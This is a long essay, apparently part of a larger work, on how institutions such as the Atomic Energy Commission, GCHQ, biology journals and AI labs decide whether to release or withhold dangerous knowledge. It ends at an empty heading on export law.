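# Institutions That Control Dangerous Technology and Knowledge: How They Decide What to Release, and Who Oversees Them

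## What institutions withhold, and the reasons for and against

Nuclear agencies, signals-intelligence agencies, biology laboratories and, more recently, AI companies hold knowledge or tools that could do great harm if they spread. Each has to decide what to release, to whom and when, often before outsiders know there is a decision to make.

Withholding information to prevent misuse can also hinder work on defences and make errors harder to correct. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from 2013, when researchers identified what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. They reported that the antitoxins against the seven known types did not neutralise it. They asked to publish without placing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, because the sequence might help someone obtain the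 poison. The journal agreed because no antitoxin was known, but this decision also shut out most of the groups that could have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

### What a holder can keep back

The toxin researchers announced that the toxin existed and described how it behaved, withholding only the sequence. Other holders withhold more or less than this. A holder can conceal that a result exists, admit that it has a result but conceal the finding, or publish the finding but conceal the method. It can also explain the method but keep the working tool, such as a virus stock, a piece of attack software or a trained AI model. Or it can keep the tool on its own premises and give other people controlled access to it.

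Different kinds of information carry different risks, and much of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that was already in print. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm, so pointing out a potent one shortens the search.

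Sometimes the valuable information is simply that a result exists, even though this looks like the safest thing to reveal. Once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb works, every other country knows that one can be built. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of harm caused by drawing attention to a weapon. The public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

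Trying to conceal information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A public dispute over whether to release a result shows others which result to look for, which is one reason to decide early, ideally before doing the work. For example, Bostrom notes that the United States might choose not to pursue electromagnetic-pulse weapons aggressively, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do and would lose the most if the designs spread.

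Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause but expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an "information hazard" does not settle whether anyone should withhold it. Most of the hard cases involve dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm.

### From full publication to destruction

Institutions have a range of options between telling everyone and telling no one. The Partnership on AI, a body of AI companies, researchers and other groups, has collected many of these options for AI research, and most also apply in other fields.

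| Option | What the holder does | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Releases the finding, the method and any tool to everyone | Nobody can take it back |
| Delayed release | Publishes later, on a set date or after a set event | A competitor may release something similar first, without safeguards |
| Staged release | Releases a technology in steps, with time to observe effects between them | Outsiders may work out the rest from the early steps |
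| Coordinated disclosure | Tells those who can fix a flaw first and the public later | There may be nobody obvious to tell |
| Redaction | Removes parts of a document before others may read it | Other researchers cannot repeat the work |
| Restricted access | Lets only approved users use a tool or see a result, under its conditions | Someone must vet the users and enforce the conditions |
| Non-disclosure | Tells nobody outside | Errors go uncorrected |
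| Destruction | Destroys the materials and records | Defenders lose the result, and others may still find it |

Governments can withhold information by classifying it, which legally restricts it to people they have cleared. Researchers can also withhold a discovery by destroying the materials behind it, which leaves few traces. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published, but nobody knows how often this happens.

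The intermediate options have serious critics. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the committee behind the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that his journal had adopted a general policy in 2012 against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. He argued that redaction prevents peer review and later research. Selective sharing raises questions that a journal cannot answer: who holds the data, who chooses the recipients, and how a university would keep the material confidential. These objections are strongest when the withheld item is a text, which a recipient can copy, and weaker when it is a tool that the holder runs on its own computers, because the holder can limit how many requests others send or cut a user off.

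Withholding also deprives the discoverer of credit. As a partial remedy, the Partnership on AI suggests that the researcher immediately publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the paper that can later prove the paper already existed. But withholding can benefit a company, which may say that it is restricting a release for safety when it mainly wants to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders can hardly tell the two motives apart.

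### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, citing possible misuse. Both the company and its critics argued in terms borrowed from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the lessons of that field apply to AI, and argues that publication helps both attackers and defenders, by amounts that differ from field to field.

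How much a release helps an attacker depends on whether he would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether he can use it. Attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it gain the most. Who is in this group depends on what the institution releases. A scientific insight helps the very capable, finished code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps anyone who could not pay for the training. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will start work on a fix, whether a good fix is possible, and what it costs to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

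Software does well on all of these. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so keeping one secret gives little protection. Door locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in apartment buildings and hotels, and he said that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would fully prevent people from exploiting it. He came from computer security, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses resist every attempt at a vaccine. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. Publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan build weapons to destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge blueprints don't help anyone build a bunker.

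On this account, AI is often more like locks than software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detectors offer only limited help. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that when they filtered its output through their detector, the articles that got past were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

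The conclusion depends on where the weakness lies. When an AI system finds flaws in software, people can patch the code, so by the same reasoning disclosure to the software's makers should look much better than disclosure does for cloned voices. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the general benefits of open science, so a result can fail their test and still deserve publication.

Even with the framework, people disagree about particular cases. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that an engineered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. The Australian government supported publication largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Critics answered that smallpox kills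 about 30% of the people it infects, and that such information could only endanger the public. Lewis and colleagues do not settle the dispute, though they suggest that "raising the alarm" needs a stronger justification when the worst outcome threatens civilisation. For the botulinum toxin, which is hard to spread widely, they lean towards at least limited disclosure.

### When withholding helps

The case for keeping a weakness secret is clearest when the holder tells the people who can repair it, and they finish the repair before someone else discovers the weakness independently. The repair must also be installed by then, because a patch protects no one until it is installed.

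The longer a repair takes, the more likely it is that a hostile group will find the flaw first. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 2% chance each month of finding it independently. The risk that it does so before the repair is finished is about 6% if the repair takes three months and about 52% if it takes three years. Researchers have tried to measure the real rate for software flaws.

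The botulinum case failed the first condition because the laboratories that could have tested or developed antitoxins did not have the sequence. AI research can fail it because nobody is responsible for fixing the weakness. The Partnership on AI points out that a company such as Microsoft or Apple is responsible for flaws in its own software, but a method for making realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, which no company maintains. Researchers who build detectors might be the right people to tell, but anyone can claim to be one, and looking for them can itself reveal the secret.

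When a danger has no fix, as with nuclear weapons, withholding information can still delay others from acquiring it if rediscovery is slow and expensive. But the secrecy then has no natural end date, so its drawbacks can continue indefinitely.

Holders of dangerous knowledge often justify releasing it by saying that somebody else will publish it soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that it matters whether attackers would discover the knowledge themselves, but they reject the argument when the other publisher would be a fellow researcher. They say each researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This seems right as a rule for setting a profession's norms, since otherwise every member could excuse publishing by pointing to the others. It is less helpful to a single laboratory that knows a rival's paper will appear next week.

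### The unilateralist's curse

Several institutions may hold the same result, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will release harmful things too often, even if every member is well-meaning and unbiased, because the most optimistic member acts regardless of the others' doubts.

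Suppose ten laboratories hold the same finding, publishing it would do harm, and each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For N laboratories with an error rate of p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With twenty laboratories and the same 10% error rate, it rises to 88%. If all ten laboratories instead rely on a single risk assessment that has a 10% chance of being wrong, they err together, and the chance of publication is 10%.

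The same arithmetic applies to the opposite error, blocking a release that would do good. If all ten must consent and each has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing a danger, the group blocks something useful about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council, and any scheme that requires approval by several bodies has this drawback. In the botulinum toxin case, only one group held the sequence, so its caution alone kept everyone else from checking the claim.

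The natural remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the holders to talk before any of them publishes, although explaining a secret to the others may mean disclosing it. A holder who cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse. It should ask what the result is probably worth if every other holder has decided against publishing, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each holder's estimate of the benefit contains a random error, and with four holders each should publish only if its estimate exceeds zero by one standard deviation of that error.

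Holders can also agree on who decides. Even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the choice to the tallest person, would cut the risk in the ten-laboratory example from 65% to 10%. Under a majority vote, six of the ten would have to make the same mistake, and if they judged independently, that would happen about once in 7,000 cases. Biologists came close to such an arrangement in 1974, when a large group of American researchers suspended work on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February at Asilomar, California, could agree on guidelines.

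Bostrom and colleagues call the general duty to hold back in these situations the principle of conformity, and they raise an objection to it themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, though the others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have sided with Ellsberg.

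The second response concedes a lot, since outsiders cannot vote on a document they have not seen. The model assumes that every holder cares only about the common good, and that assumption may offer a better way to distinguish the cases. Officials have a personal reason to keep a document secret when it exposes their failures, so their agreement is poor evidence that secrecy serves the public. Ten laboratories with a dangerous virus are closer to what the model describes.

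Deciding who gets a vote also means asking who has a right to one. A laboratory can judge a danger correctly and still lack both legitimacy and accountability. An institution is legitimate if it is entitled to decide, whether or not people trust it. It is accountable if it must explain its decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences.

### The American default for basic research

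The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189 (National Security Decision Directive 189), set the US rules for restricting federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. The term means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. The agency has to consider whether to classify the work before it awards the money, and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides for it.

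The directive came out of a Cold War argument about Soviet acquisition of American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that the losses were real but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for little of them. In 2008, after complaints about new restrictions since the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Department ordered its agencies to respect the directive, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), the directive's principles still largely govern federal research policy, though additional rules apply to risky biological research.

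Its weakness is that it offers only two options, open or secret. The biologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman told the National Academies that much research falls between the two, and Imperiale proposed temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. Other participants replied that foreign governments now fund and publish such work too, which limits what the United States can achieve by withholding its own.

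Export controls fill the gap badly. Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told the same committee that these controls do not cover exchanges between US citizens inside the country. The controls can also give researchers a reason to publish sensitive results. A researcher who voluntarily agrees to limit communication of a result may bring it under export control, but properly publishing an unrestricted result can remove it from the Commerce Department's controls, however sensitive it is.

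NSDD-189 is also limited to federally funded research, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. A company that pays for its own research, as the large AI developers mostly do, therefore has no equivalent default and decides for itself what to release, unless some other law applies.

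## The US Atomic Energy Commission and nuclear secrets

From 1947 until January 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, controlled American nuclear weapons research, reactors and the information about both. It took over a system of secrecy that university physicists had begun in 1939, when there was no rule or agency to guide them.

### The physicists' attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom and releases more neutrons, which break up further atoms. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and disliked secrecy on principle (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). In December 1938, researchers in Germany found that neutrons can split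 uranium. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many new neutrons each split released.

Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia experiments had shown that uranium releases about two neutrons per fission. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. When Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding them, Fermi still disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

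Almost at once Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the same basic finding in *Nature*. Szilard's letter to him in February had said that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything, but none came. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris a full plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its work.

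Joliot-Curie first replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, then that he would publish. His next note, which *Nature* printed on 22 April, estimated three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them decided to warn the British government, and three wrote to the authorities in Germany. The note thus helped start the official research that Szilard had feared.

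The plan needed everyone's consent, so a single refusal ended it, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But Joliot-Curie also had his own interests to consider, since he might have trouble raising money for nuclear power research if others published first. The proposal had come to him from two refugees who were marginal figures in Columbia physics, and he doubted that every laboratory would stick to it. An American press release had even wrongly claimed that the Washington group had found his result before him. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

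By mid-1940 most of these obstacles were gone. War had stopped open publication in France, Britain and Germany, so American authors had less reason to fear that someone abroad would publish first. The US government still left the matter to the physicists, and an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed that it described the first step towards plutonium, and it drew protests from as far away as Britain.

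Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to appoint a committee on publications, and he asked journal editors to send it papers on fission before printing them. The members reviewed papers by post, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. The system worked without every author's agreement because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Breit also promised authors that they would eventually get credit, with the original date. The *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

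Szilard's scheme inadvertently alerted a Soviet physicist. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### Compartments and the Smyth Report

The US Army took charge of the bomb project in June 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work into compartments so that most people learned only what their own job required. Harry Truman served nearly three months as vice president without learning what the project was for. A few congressional leaders knew, because the project needed their help to get its funding through Congress.

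The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable fact about the atomic bomb, that it would work. Quist's *Declassifying Classified Information* counts the bombing as the first major declassification of American atomic information. The second came within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, when the government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, better known as the Smyth Report.

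In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that the report was supported both by people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and by people who wanted to reveal as little as possible. The first group thought citizens had to understand the weapon to judge policy. The second thought too many people knew parts of the story for all of them to stay silent, and that an official account would limit what they could say. In his foreword to the report, Groves wrote that it contained all the scientific information that security allowed, and told readers not to ask anyone for more.

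Smyth worked under a written rule, and Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, checked the final draft against it paragraph by paragraph. The rule had three parts:

1. The item was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American researchers.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from existing knowledge plus the fact that the project had succeeded.
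3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Quist says each item had to pass all three tests, but the wording he quotes joins the last two with "or", which would make the rule looser.

The fifteen-scientist test is meant to measure how easily a rival could rediscover a fact independently. Any one fact that passes saves a rival at most fifteen person-years of work. But the test is applied to each fact separately, and a rival who reads the whole book is saved the work of finding all of them. Smyth insisted that the book was not a blueprint. He had left out many engineering secrets, including a problem that nearly stopped the Hanford plutonium plant from working, because they would help bomb-makers a great deal and citizens hardly at all.

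### Restricted Data and the declassification guides

While governments discussed proposals for international control, including the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the AEC and a legal category called Restricted Data. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the AEC had removed it.

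Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a piece of information is secret, but Restricted Data is secret without any such decision. A new idea about weapon design falls into the category as soon as someone has it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Taken literally, the definition includes ideas that a private citizen works out from library books. According to Quist, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that classify information.

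The five commissioners could release the data only if they found that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". They released relatively little under this standard. In 1954 Congress changed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", partly so that civilian industry could use more of the information.

The practical rules came from seven scientists whom Groves appointed in November 1945, including Robert Oppenheimer, with Tolman as chairman. They reported in fifteen days. They did not believe that concealing science could protect the country in the long term. They wrote that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the United States "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. They divided the project's information into three classes.

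| Class | Examples | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| I | General instruments, much basic chemistry, medical research | Immediately |
| II | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theory of production plants | At a date that depends on the likelihood of war |
| III | Weapon designs, production figures, stockpiles | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

Truman approved the first declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the review system, described it in *Physics Today* in 1950. A laboratory director vouched that a paper complied with the guide. Reviewers from the project's own laboratories then checked it in detail and passed borderline cases to a committee of senior reviewers, and the Director of Classification made the final decision. The guide was itself secret because an accurate list of what to conceal would reveal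 too much, so authors without clearance could not read the rules that applied to them.

Reviewers argued over how precise a number could be before it became dangerous, and whether facts that were harmless separately became harmful when collected in one volume. The Commission still declassified 1,250 technical papers in 1949, and 60% of them did not have to go through the central office.

Writing about policy was much harder. Manley imagined a project employee who wrote a general article on the hydrogen bomb and left out every secret. The article might go through ten offices and divisions, then the commissioners, three advisory or supervisory committees, the Defense and State Departments and finally the President. When people without clearance wrote such articles, the Commission refused to comment because a comment might reveal classified information. Manley thought the country was making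 atomic policy with almost no knowledge of important facts.

### The radiation experiments

Tolman's committee had put medical research in the class for immediate release, but the AEC kept some of it secret. Doctors working for the bomb project had injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it disclosed nothing the guide protected.

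Two months later an AEC declassification officer disagreed. The report did not say that the patients had consented, and the officer feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton created in January 1994, published the comments in *The AEC's Reaction* after they turned up at Oak Ridge.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this reasoning a general policy. He ordered Oak Ridge to withhold and classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted these words when ACHRE released the memo. In the full text, which *U.S. AEC document* (2012) reproduces, Haywood exempted documents on treatments that benefited patients and ordered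 staff to check whether three reports then awaiting declassification had already reached outsiders.

The same month, Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, set conditions for future experiments. Researchers had to expect that the work might benefit the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. The AEC applied the same conditions when deciding which earlier secret experiments to declassify. Seventeen plutonium injections met neither condition, so the AEC kept the reports on them secret. The main report, whose data supported safety procedures for plutonium workers, stayed closed to the public until 1971.

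Insurance and public relations officials also read medical papers before release, at least until 1949. In 1948 the insurance branch worried that one paper might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees, according to documents ACHRE collected.

In its 1995 final report, ACHRE found that the AEC had told the public it kept secrets only for national security, while officials privately justified secrecy by concerns about public relations and legal liability. Officials sometimes lied, as when the AEC denied that it sponsored human experiments, and researchers used a cover story when they collected the bones of stillborn infants. The committee also found that since about 1950 the government had very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. Some officials in 1947 may have believed that bad publicity would itself endanger national security. That belief may explain the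 memo, but it is a poor defence of it, because the same reasoning could make any embarrassing fact a security matter.

In its report, published 48 years after the memo, ACHRE judged that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage to individuals, communities and the government than the radiation had done in physical harm (quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). The committee recommended apologies and compensation for subjects from whom officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

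### Oversight behind closed doors

Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. The 1946 Act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the agency had to explain itself to elected politicians. But the committee did much of its work in closed session, and voters could seldom judge either body. When the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, proposed discussing whether to publish the size of the bomb stockpile, a remark from Truman quickly ended the matter, according to Manley. The newspaper report *U.S. May Lift Lid a Little on Secrets of Atomic Warfare* describes Wilson telling the committee in February 1949 that the AEC was struggling to explain to Americans how to protect themselves from atomic bombs without informing the whole world.

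That autumn, after the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of nine scientists and engineers. All eight who attended advised against the programme, and six thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed the programme. McMahon lobbied for it, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

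An elected president decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, but the public could not read the scientists' advice on it until the 1970s. When the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, the charges against him included his opposition to the bomb. This probably discouraged later advisers from dissenting.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Commission the conflicting duties of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and regulating them. In the mid-1960s the AEC updated a 1957 study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could be more serious than the earlier study had suggested. It did not release the papers from the update until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for them. The Joint Committee was a weak check here because most of its members wanted nuclear power to succeed as much as the Commission did.

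Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began regulating civilian reactors, and a separate agency took over nuclear research and weapons. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, the same year Congress dissolved the Joint Committee. The reform separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but left weapons secrets with the agency that builds the weapons. The Secretary of Energy now decides which Restricted Data to release.

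### Whether secrecy slowed other countries

Defenders of nuclear secrecy say that it delayed rivals, and their best evidence comes from 1940. German scientists mismeasured how much carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on it as a material for reactors. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart argues that the figure Pegram asked Fermi to withhold could have led them to choose differently. It is unusual to know the withheld fact, the rival who needed it and the mistake it would have corrected. Even so, the secrecy mattered only because the Germans had made that mistake.

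Defenders of the secrecy that followed Hiroshima argue that a country without the designs and manufacturing methods has to repeat expensive engineering work. In late 1969, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, set up a task force on secrecy, which partly agreed. The task force thought classification was most useful for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. But it also thought that the government could cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90%, and that a secret was unlikely to last five years and might last only one.

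The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Secrecy failed partly because spies such as Klaus Fuchs had supplied information from inside the project. Critics cite the test as proof of that failure, but it provides little evidence about what secrecy achieves when secrets are kept.

Smyth doubted that spies or American publications had helped other countries much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He thought more secrecy might have delayed them by a few months, or a year or two. He was defending his own report, but his point about the hydrogen bomb was stronger. The United States had officially released no information about it, yet the Soviet Union still built one quickly. Britain tested one in 1957 and China in 1967.

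This evidence suggests that secrecy can delay a large industrial state by months or a few years. Such a delay mattered a great deal during the Second World War but much less over the decades that followed. Secrecy may delay smaller countries for longer, but international treaties and controls on nuclear materials also slowed them, and the effects are hard to separate.

### The *Progressive* case

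In 1979 the government tried to apply the born-secret rule to a man who had never had a security clearance. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to put together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print it as an argument against nuclear secrecy. The Department of Energy said the article contained Restricted Data and asked for changes. The editors refused, and the government sued.

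In March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing. He accepted that the article did not tell anyone how to build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly barring it would restrict the freedom of the press.

To win the injunction, officials had to submit sworn statements about the article, and these gave readers reason to think that Morland was right. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this to Senator John Glenn and later wrote a book on the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Thirty years earlier, the AEC had avoided confirming outsiders' articles by refusing to comment on them. A researcher for the defence also found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library,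 which the government had declassified by mistake.

The injunction stopped *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article for about six months, but others could repeat his work. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected public information about nuclear weapons, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

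The government had gone to court over a general account of a weapon, but it had no practical way to stop people from putting one together from facts that were already public. Defenders of secrecy can reply that a general account is far from a working design, and that the engineering details stayed secret. Because the government withdrew, the appeals court never decided whether Congress may restrict ideas that a private person assembles from open sources. The born-secret provision remains in force.

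## The NSA and the academic cryptographers

The Atomic Energy Act covered every idea about nuclear weapons, even a private citizen's, but no such law covered cryptography, the science of making ciphers. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish cryptographic ideas that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep out of print. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects the American government's own. A strong cipher that anyone can buy protects American banks, but it also protects foreign governments whose messages the NSA wants to read.

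### How public-key cryptography works

In traditional cryptography, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange secret messages. The key is a number that controls how the cipher scrambles and unscrambles the text. An army has to deliver keys to all its units, and people who have never met can't communicate secretly.

Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret first. The recipient makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The method depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In the RSA system, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. An eavesdropper would need the primes to read the messages, and cannot feasibly recover them from a product hundreds of digits long. In many public-key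 systems, the recipient can also use the private key to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A related method, key exchange, lets two people agree on a secret number while someone listens. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same and sends back 19. Alice then raises 19 to the 6th power, and Bob raises 8 to the 15th. Both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 2, which is their secret number. The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not 2. He could find it by trying every power, which is easy here but impractical with very large numbers.

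### GCHQ's secret discovery

British government cryptographers were the first to discover both public-key encryption and key exchange. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, in the group that secured government communications. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing keys was difficult for the armed forces in the 1960s, but everyone assumed that secret communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on a proposed system. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only the mixture. The recipient needed no shared key because he took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could in theory. The method in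 his January 1970 report required look-up tables too large to build.

In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the one later known as RSA. Malcolm Williamson described another in January 1974, and later devised the key exchange that Alice and Bob used, but did not write it up until August 1976. By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference, and that November they published the same key exchange. Ralph Merkle, who became Hellman's student, had independently worked on how strangers could agree on a key. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT produced RSA, which is named after their initials. They offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

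GCHQ said nothing for another twenty years. Ellis defended this secrecy, arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so its practitioners disclose a secret only once keeping it no longer brings any benefit. GCHQ published his account in December 1997, a few weeks after he died. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

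The secrecy had little benefit that outsiders can see. It may have kept a useful method from foreign governments for about three years after Cocks made it practical. But GCHQ apparently did not use the method in that time, since Ellis wrote in an internal note in December 1977 that people were only then considering applications. Once RSA was public, staying silent could at most hide how much GCHQ knew.

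Secrecy meant that fewer people thought about what the method was for. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see it as a solution to the problem of managing keys and never thought of digital signatures. The first claim fits badly with Ellis's account, which starts from the problem of managing keys, but the academics did see civilian uses that GCHQ had missed. The NSA's historian, Johnson (1998), records in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that the agency itself later used the RSA technique to exchange keys in its secure telephones.

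### Export law, patents and grants

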